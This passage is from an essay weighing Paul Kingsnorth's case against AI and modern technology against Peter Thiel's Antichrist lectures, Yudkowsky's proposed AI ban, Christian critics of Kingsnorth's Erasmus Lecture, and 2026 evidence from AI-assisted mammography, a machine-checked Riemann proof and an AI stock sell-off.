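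The theory is weaker where it moves from regulation to a world state. European AI rules require nothing close to the monitoring of every keystroke. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has slowed the spread of the bomb since 1970 with international inspectors but no world government. Thiel told Robinson that countries should negotiate trade treaties, provided they send negotiators who don't believe in free trade and will hold out for good terms. He gives no reason why they could not negotiate an AI treaty the same way.

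Thiel also ranks the Antichrist above Armageddon because, he says, nobody is worried about the Antichrist. Neglect may be a reason to think harder about a danger, but it doesn't make the danger likely. Farrow writes in *Corrupting the Katechon* that other people do discuss the subject. Kingsnorth is one example, and his book came out in the same month as Thiel's San Francisco lectures.

Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* says that, in practice, Thiel's argument means whoever slows technology down prepares the way for the Antichrist and whoever speeds it up resists him. Lichtenberg thinks this closes the debate, because nobody can discuss the design of an AI law in good faith with people they see as the Antichrist's legionnaires. Kingsnorth's language carries the same risk, because if AI is an attempt to replace God, a hospital's reasons for buying it hardly seem worth hearing.

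### Two accounts of one danger

The journalist Leighton Woodhouse, who interviewed Kingsnorth at a camp in Wyoming, remarks in *Is Peter Thiel the Antichrist?* that Thiel could as easily have pointed to Kingsnorth as to Thunberg, and that Kingsnorth would probably say the same about Thiel. Kingsnorth happily calls himself a Luddite, but he told Sayers that the Luddites rejected "certain types of technology" that were going to enslave them, which is a narrower aim than stopping all science.

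The two men agree on more than these labels suggest. Both take the Antichrist seriously and are unsure what form he would have. Thiel told Robinson that one can think of the Antichrist as a type, a system or a person. Both men also think AI could be catastrophic and fear a worldwide system that nobody can leave. A state that monitored every keystroke would horrify Kingsnorth as much as Thiel, because Kingsnorth counts state power as part of the Machine.

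Thiel and Kingsnorth disagree about who is being tempted. Thiel thinks ordinary people will hand their freedom to anyone who promises safety, because they are afraid. Kingsnorth thinks the people building the technology want the powers of a god, and that everyone else follows because each new device makes life easier. They also disagree about growth, which Thiel thinks keeps the peace and Kingsnorth blames for weakening people's ties.

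They also disagree about politics. Thiel told Robinson that Mother Teresa was a greater saint than Constantine, the first Christian emperor of Rome, but that part of him still prefers "the Christianity of Constantine". That preference is close to the civilizational Christianity that Kingsnorth condemns, which values the faith for its use to the West.

Thiel and Wolfe's essay on Bacon gives Kingsnorth his best reply to Thiel. They find it sacrilegious that the scientists on Bacon's island aim at "all things possible", because the Bible reserves that power for God. But that aim fairly describes what some people want from superintelligence, and Kurzweil's "Not yet" expresses much the same ambition. Thiel and Wolfe treat Bacon's kind of Antichrist as out of date because people have lost their faith in science. If AI restores that faith, a tyrant could again win followers by promising them cures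 and wealth.

The growth Thiel wants could also supply the means for a tyrannical world state. The state he fears would need to collect and sort information about everyone, and better AI would make that much cheaper. He partly recognises that his own side could produce the Antichrist, since he told Robinson that the United States is a natural candidate both for that role and for the power that holds the Antichrist back.

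If Kingsnorth is right about AI, his problem is how to stop it. He told Sayers that he will never use an AI, but his refusal will not prevent companies from building one. A ban would probably require states to act together, and he distrusts the power they would need.

### What Yudkowsky proposed

Kingsnorth called Yudkowsky "a kind of Silicon Valley Ted Kaczynski", after the American who killed three people with home-made bombs in a campaign against industrial society. According to Kingsnorth, Yudkowsky wants to bomb the data centres and destroy the electricity network of any country that develops AI.

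This summary is too loose. In a March 2023 Time article, Yudkowsky proposed an indefinite worldwide ban on large AI training runs. Governments would agree to track the specialised chips and limit the computing power anyone could use. He said they should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at the risk of war. He did not propose attacking electricity networks. He had in mind states using force to uphold an international ban, whereas Kaczynski acted alone and wanted industrial society to collapse.

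The difference matters because Kingsnorth repeats a common objection to Yudkowsky, that if we stopped building AI, someone else would build it. An international ban is meant to prevent that. The ban might fail, but the objection alone doesn't show that it would.

The ban is also closer to what Thiel fears than anything Kingsnorth wants is. Yudkowsky wrote that the limit on computing power would have to fall as training methods became more efficient, so inspectors would need to watch smaller and smaller systems. This gives some support to Thiel's worry, even though the inspections would begin with large data centres.

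Kingsnorth compares Yudkowsky to Kaczynski, but he is in one respect more radical than Yudkowsky, who would leave the use of force to governments. Kingsnorth told Sayers that bombing data centres would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, although he doubted it would work for long. He believes in non-violent direct action, and thinks people may destroy a technology that threatens life as long as they harm nobody.

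### The evidence of 2026

Kingsnorth asks what problem AI is trying to solve, and there is a clear answer in medicine. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports on a Swedish randomised trial of about 106,000 women. Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of breast cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for two radiologists working without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers diagnosed between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but that difference could have been due to chance.

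The trial refutes the suggestion that nobody knows what AI is for. It doesn't answer Kingsnorth's complaint about superintelligence, because software that reads breast scans is a specialised tool that doesn't require a godlike mind. He could also warn that hospitals will come to depend on the software, as in his idea of the progress trap. But a woman whose cancer it helped to find early would have good reason to accept that dependence.

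In September 2025, Kingsnorth also gave Sayers a rough test of his fears. Over the next five years, he said, either AI would prove to be a bubble and burst, and "we've all made a fuss about nothing", or people would be moving into "very uncharted territory". Fourteen months later, there was evidence for both outcomes.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reported that he had found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks (*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Mathematicians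 had failed to prove the conjecture for more than 160 years, so AI can no longer plausibly be called "a fuss about nothing".

Shares in AI companies had meanwhile fallen sharply. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (The Next Web, 2026) reported that the Nasdaq Composite, an index weighted towards technology companies, dropped 5.5% on 5 November. *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (Reuters, 2026) reported that investors were worried about financing and returns on AI spending, and about whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. These doubts are about who will make money and how soon. British railway shares collapsed in the late 1840s and the railways remained, so a crash in AI shares would not mean that the technology had failed, and Kingsnorth's two outcomes can happen together.

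The proof also bears on his fear of machines that nobody understands. People could establish that it was correct without knowing how Claude works, because Lean checked each step independently. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein also confirmed a shorter, 76,000-line version by computer (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026), but few people will read even that. Kingsnorth might reasonably ask what people gain from knowledge they can verify but not follow. That worry about human understanding doesn't require anything demonic in the machine. Thiel could take the same proof as a sign that science is moving again, and Kingsnorth's five-year test can't settle which reading is right.

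## Why he will not join the right, and what he proposes instead

Kingsnorth has much in common with the right, but he refuses to ally with it. He wants people to have roots, a faith and a past, he dislikes much of what the cultural left says about sex and nationhood, and he homeschools his children. He explained his refusal in the Erasmus Lecture of October 2024, shortly before Trump won his second term. First Things, the conservative religious magazine that later ran Thiel and Wolfe's essay on Bacon, hosted the lecture and published the text as *Against Christian Civilization*.

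### The Erasmus Lecture

Kingsnorth begins at Little Bighorn, the Montana battlefield where Sioux and Cheyenne warriors defeated General Custer in 1876. He introduces Ohiyesa, or Charles Eastman, a Dakota doctor and writer who became a Christian. After 35 years in the faith, Ohiyesa decided that Christianity and modern civilization could not be reconciled. Kingsnorth asks whether God might agree with him.

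Kingsnorth accepts much of what conservatives say about the West's decline. He agrees with the historian Christopher Dawson that only the Church ever unified Western culture, and he thinks the loss of Christian faith explains much of the present disorder. But he calls it "a deadly mistake" to conclude, as many people do, that reviving Christianity would revive the West.

Kingsnorth describes five attitudes to religion. Scientific atheists regard it as primitive nonsense. Liberal relativists let everyone worship as they like, provided religion keeps to its place. Serious religion means that people follow what they believe to be the truth, wherever it leads. Cultural religion mostly means going to church at Christmas and Easter. Civilizational religion appears in a crisis, when people try to rebuild a culture with the faith that once held it together, whether or not they think that faith is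 true.

His first example is Ayaan Hirsi Ali, a Somali-born writer and former atheist who announced her conversion to Christianity in 2023. She wrote that authoritarian China and Russia, global Islamism and "woke ideology" threatened the West, and that secular tools had failed against them. Kingsnorth acknowledges that she also found life without spiritual comfort unendurable, but he thinks she mostly uses her essay to recruit Christianity for a war.

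Kingsnorth's second example is the psychologist Jordan Peterson. In a short film addressed to the churches, Peterson urged them to stop fighting for social justice and to remind young men that they have a woman to find and a land to conquer. Kingsnorth points out that the film never mentions Jesus. He answers it with a passage from the Letter of James that condemns the rich for holding back their workers' wages.

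Kingsnorth then compares the Western economy with the seven deadly sins. Greed and envy drive growth, advertisers exploit lust and gluttony, and the leisure industry caters to sloth. Without greed and envy, he says, the economy would collapse "in five minutes". Bernard Mandeville said something similar in *The Fable of the Bees* (1714), but in defence of commerce, because vice kept people in work. Kingsnorth's comparison is awkward for anyone who wants both Christian morals and the fastest possible growth. But people also work to feed their children, so an economy without greed would probably shrink rather than collapse.

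Kingsnorth ends by condemning all civilization because, he argues, cities, armies and stored wealth are what Jesus told people to give up. "Our work is not to 'defend the West.' That's idol worship," he says, and the real work is repentance. He thinks monks and hermits created Christian culture almost by accident while trying to pray.

The lecture names neither Musk nor Thiel, so applying it to the tech right is an inference. The only member of Trump's circle it names is Steve Bannon, who opposes the tech right within the movement. The lecture's charge of using religion as a tool fits Musk fairly well, because he had told Peterson that July that he was a cultural Christian who admired the teachings of Jesus but wasn't especially religious. Thiel is harder to place because he likes the Christianity of Constantine but seems to believe the faith is true. Kingsnorth's attack on growth applies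 to him better than that charge does.

### The replies

The best replies came from other Christians, who accept that Christianity is not a tool for saving the West but object to what Kingsnorth says about civilization. Peter Leithart argues in First Things that Kingsnorth starts the Bible's story with the garden in the second chapter of Genesis, and so misses the first chapter, where God gives humans dominion over the earth before anyone has sinned. On this reading, building and technology are part of what people are for. Leithart adds that Jesus told his disciples to teach his commandments to the nations. If those commandments don't apply to political power, Leithart says, Kingsnorth has accepted the premise of modern liberalism.

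Trevin Wax, writing for The Gospel Coalition, an evangelical website, adds that the Bible ends in a city, the new Jerusalem. He asks why Kingsnorth lists the West's sins but leaves out its hospitals and schools. He also doubts the contrast between mystics and builders, because many monks supported Christian rulers. Wax thinks Kingsnorth is also unfair to Hirsi Ali, because he criticizes her for coming to Christianity by a different route from his own.

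The reply that bears most on politics is *Christianity and Civilization*, by R. R. Reno, the editor of First Things. Reno agrees with Kingsnorth that the pillars of the West are crumbling. But he says that as an American citizen he has a duty to repair what needs repair, and that doing so betrays Christ no more than being a good husband does, as long as he loves God more than his country.

Kingsnorth answered his critics in a Substack post, "The Vagabond King", quoted in American Reformer's *Revealing the City of God*. He said he believes in Christian cultures, although they are temporary and imperfect. In his view, a culture grows from the bottom up, whereas a civilization is "built from the top-down, by the use of coercive power". When Leithart wrote to him that heaven is a city, he admitted the thought made his blood run cold. According to Patheos' *Paul Kingsnorth's Erasmus Lecture, Revisited*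 (2025), he also criticised Peterson's Alliance for Responsible Citizenship, listing teachings of Jesus that a responsible citizen would be unlikely to follow.

The distinction between culture and civilization makes the lecture's position less severe, but many things belong to both. Patheos gives the example of Notre Dame, which glorifies God even if some of the reasons for building it were political. The distinction also does not answer Reno's argument, because a citizen can help to improve a court or a school without using Christianity as a tool.

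Kingsnorth doesn't need to win this debate to make his case against the tech right, though. His critics have granted that Christians should not use their faith as a weapon in a culture war. A reader could agree with Reno about the duties of citizens and still refuse an alliance with Musk.

### "The West Must Die"

Kingsnorth had made a broader case against defending the West in "The West Must Die", an essay dated 31 May 2023 on his Substack. He reused the title for a chapter of the book. He told Sayers that the West has become an idol, which the left wants to tear down and the right defends because the left is attacking it. He compared this to a trauma response in people who have lost any real culture, and said they might start creating cultures on a human scale if they let go of the West.

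The slogan sounds more violent than the idea behind it. Kingsnorth told Sayers that he comes from the West, has children to raise in it and would rather nobody dismantled it. Elsewhere in the book he says that Western civilization is already dead, which would mean nobody has to kill it. That claim draws on forecasts such as Oswald Spengler's *The Decline of the West* (1918). The Spectator's *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?* reasonably asks how long such prophecies must wait before anyone can judge them.

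Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025), a review in a conservative Catholic publication, makes a deeper criticism, that Kingsnorth's talk of roots stays abstract because he counts the past among the four Ps but does not want to restore the culture that most of his readers inherited. In practice he looks for roots in particular places. One of the two public events he agreed to for the first half of 2026 was a convention in Norfolk on the saints of Britain. That past is real, and people can love it without defending a civilization, but it is little help to a reader in a new suburb of Phoenix.

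### Reactionary radicalism

Kingsnorth calls his politics reactionary radicalism. Religion & Liberty Online's *Rage Against the Machine. Or Don’t* notes that he borrows the phrase from the American sociologist Craig Calhoun. The UnHerd transcript of the Sayers interview misnames him "John Calhoun", who was a nineteenth-century vice-president and defender of slavery.

Calhoun was criticising the Marxist historian E. P. Thompson's account of the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the 1810s. Kingsnorth explains that the Luddites didn't fit a simple division into workers and capitalists. They were reactionary because they resisted a factory system that would destroy their trades and households and turn them into wage labourers, and radical because they wanted to change an existing order that didn't serve them either. Kingsnorth applies the term to the Fen Tigers, who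 fought the draining of the English fens, and to tribal people in India who resist dams.

Kingsnorth's book, as quoted by Blaze Media, defines a reactionary radical as someone who defends "a moral economy at the human scale", tries to limit people's needs rather than multiply them, and opposes any technology that threatens that economy. Such a person loves his own place "without excluding the outsider" and distrusts "all great agglomerations of power". That distrust rules out the tech right, whatever it says about tradition, because Musk's companies are such an agglomeration. The condition about outsiders also rules out much of the nationalist right.

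The definition is less useful for judging particular machines. Kingsnorth hates cars but told his readers that a Volkswagen camper van was the best thing he ever bought. A community would have to decide for itself whether a tractor or a telephone threatens its moral economy, and he doesn't say how it should settle disagreements.

### What he tells people to do

He is more definite about households, and calls homeschooling the most important thing a parent can do to resist the Machine. He also sorts resisters into "raw" and "cooked" barbarians, an idea he takes from James C. Scott's study of hill peoples in Southeast Asia who kept out of reach of the state. Raw barbarians flee the Machine altogether, while cooked barbarians live inside it and quietly dissent. Kingsnorth belongs to the second group, since he publishes on Substack.

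He told Sayers that everyone has to draw their own lines, because people who draw none will get "sucked in". He draws his at AI, and in his February 2026 essay *Writers Against AI* he asked other writers to join him. Supporters pledge not to use AI in their writing, not to support writers who do, and to support people whose work is entirely human-made. The second pledge amounts to a boycott. Kingsnorth said he had no funding and no plan, and that each supporter was "a campaign hub".

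Later that month, Kingsnorth reported in his newsletter, *The Monthly Salon*, that *Mortise and Tenon*, a Maine magazine for woodworkers who use hand tools, had put the campaign's logo on its masthead and built the campaign a website. He also gave up Substack's social media feature and closed his chat page, which he suspected AI bots were spamming.

### How the right has used the book

Sayers raised the political risk directly with Kingsnorth. A week earlier, the anti-immigration activist Tommy Robinson had led a large march in London, and Sayers thought a reader of the book might feel inspired to join one like it. He pointed out that Kingsnorth often uses the word "indigenous".

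Kingsnorth replied that he hardly reads the news and didn't know what was happening on the marches, but that Christian nationalism was "balls". He cited Simone Weil, the French philosopher who wrote *The Need for Roots* during the Second World War. Weil thought modern people really had lost their roots, and Kingsnorth said the Nazis had turned that loss into something monstrous. He said anyone on the hard right who talks of racial purity has "been suckered". This makes his own position clear, but readers may still use his book in ways he doesn't intend.

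Blaze Media, an American conservative outlet, reads Kingsnorth selectively. Its article opens by asking how "modern leftism and all its ills" came about, and presents him as tracing them to the French Revolution. To illustrate contempt for the four Ps, it quotes Barack Obama on working-class voters who "cling to guns or religion". It also reports Kingsnorth's view that conservatives mostly preserve the results of earlier revolutions. But it names no technologist, so a reader could finish it without learning that Kingsnorth objects to Musk or Thiel.

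Other conservatives find the book much less useful. Crisis Magazine objects to his praise for parts of *The Communist Manifesto* and to his charge that conservatism defends "oligarchic capitalism". It replies that Edmund Burke, Russell Kirk and Roger Scruton did not defend it. That is fair to those writers, but Kingsnorth's charge is easier to support against conservative governments. Religion & Liberty Online, which belongs to the free-market Acton Institute, predicts that no camp will adopt the book. It also quotes Kingsnorth's warning that the Machine can absorb its critics and sell their criticism. By his own theory, he should expect the right to adopt his attack on progressives and ignore his attack on wealth.

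### Whether withdrawal can work

Gray calls the whole remedy unreal. He thinks most people now alive would die without the Machine, and he doubts that a community could wait out a collapse. His evidence is the Russian civil war, when transport broke down and the economy broke up into local economies. Red and White armies attacked these relentlessly, and about ten million people died. In the Tambov region, the Bolsheviks burned villages and used poison gas to put down a peasant rebellion. Gray expects the same after a modern breakdown, with hungry city dwellers plundering smallholdings and warlords fighting over them until a tyrant reindustrialises.

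This is a strong objection to hoping for collapse, and Kingsnorth did tell Sayers that there is hope "precisely because everything's falling down". The objection matters less to a family that bans smartphones now, before any collapse. Gray also mentions the many people who cannot afford a smallholding in Ireland, but most of what Kingsnorth recommends, apart from homeschooling, costs little.

The Amish, whose communities decide together which technologies to accept, number roughly 400,000 in North America and are growing fast. They show that people can limit technology for generations inside an industrial country, but American law protects them. In 1972, for example, the Supreme Court ruled that Wisconsin could not force Amish parents to keep their children in school after the eighth grade. Tibet had no such protection when China invaded. A withdrawn community's survival seems to depend heavily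 on who governs the land around it, which is a reason to care about politics.

Crisis Magazine's reviewer makes a different complaint, that the remedy is too vague to try. Kingsnorth's closing advice in the book is to "raindance on the astroturf", by which he means calling down the spirit, remembering our ancestors and reclaiming our stories. The reviewer asks how anyone can live free of something Kingsnorth describes as a tendency within us. The difficulty is worse if the Machine is simply modernity, as Charles Repp concluded in Philosophy Now, because then nobody can tell when they have left it. The pledges on AI avoid this problem because a writer knows whether he has kept them, at least while he can still tell which of his tools contain AI. Kingsnorth promises only not to use it "consciously".

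### Who is left in charge

The pledges do not stop the technology companies from carrying on. Kingsnorth writes that Anthropic pirated four of his books, including *Alexandria*, a novel in which an AI tries to remove humanity from the earth. His refusal to use AI could not have prevented this. Writers won some redress through a class action, which Anthropic settled in September 2025 for $1.5 billion. Kingsnorth celebrates the settlement as a victory for "the little guy", though he calls the sum peanuts for a company then worth almost $350 billion. But the writers won it through copyright law and a federal court, both parts of the state he distrusts.

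His timetable is a problem too. In the same essay he takes seriously a warning from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI might be only a year from building its successors without human help. Yet in the book he hopes to prepare a "seedbed" for a culture that may grow up long after everyone now alive is dead. His monks could wait while Rome fell because nobody then was trying to build a superhuman mind.

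Kingsnorth leaves room for political action. He told Sayers that people should discuss what to do politically, and his definition of reactionary radicalism includes opposing dangerous technologies. The Luddites, whom he admires, did much more than withdraw. They wrote to employers, petitioned Parliament and broke frames, and the government responded by sending thousands of troops and, in 1812, making frame-breaking punishable by death.
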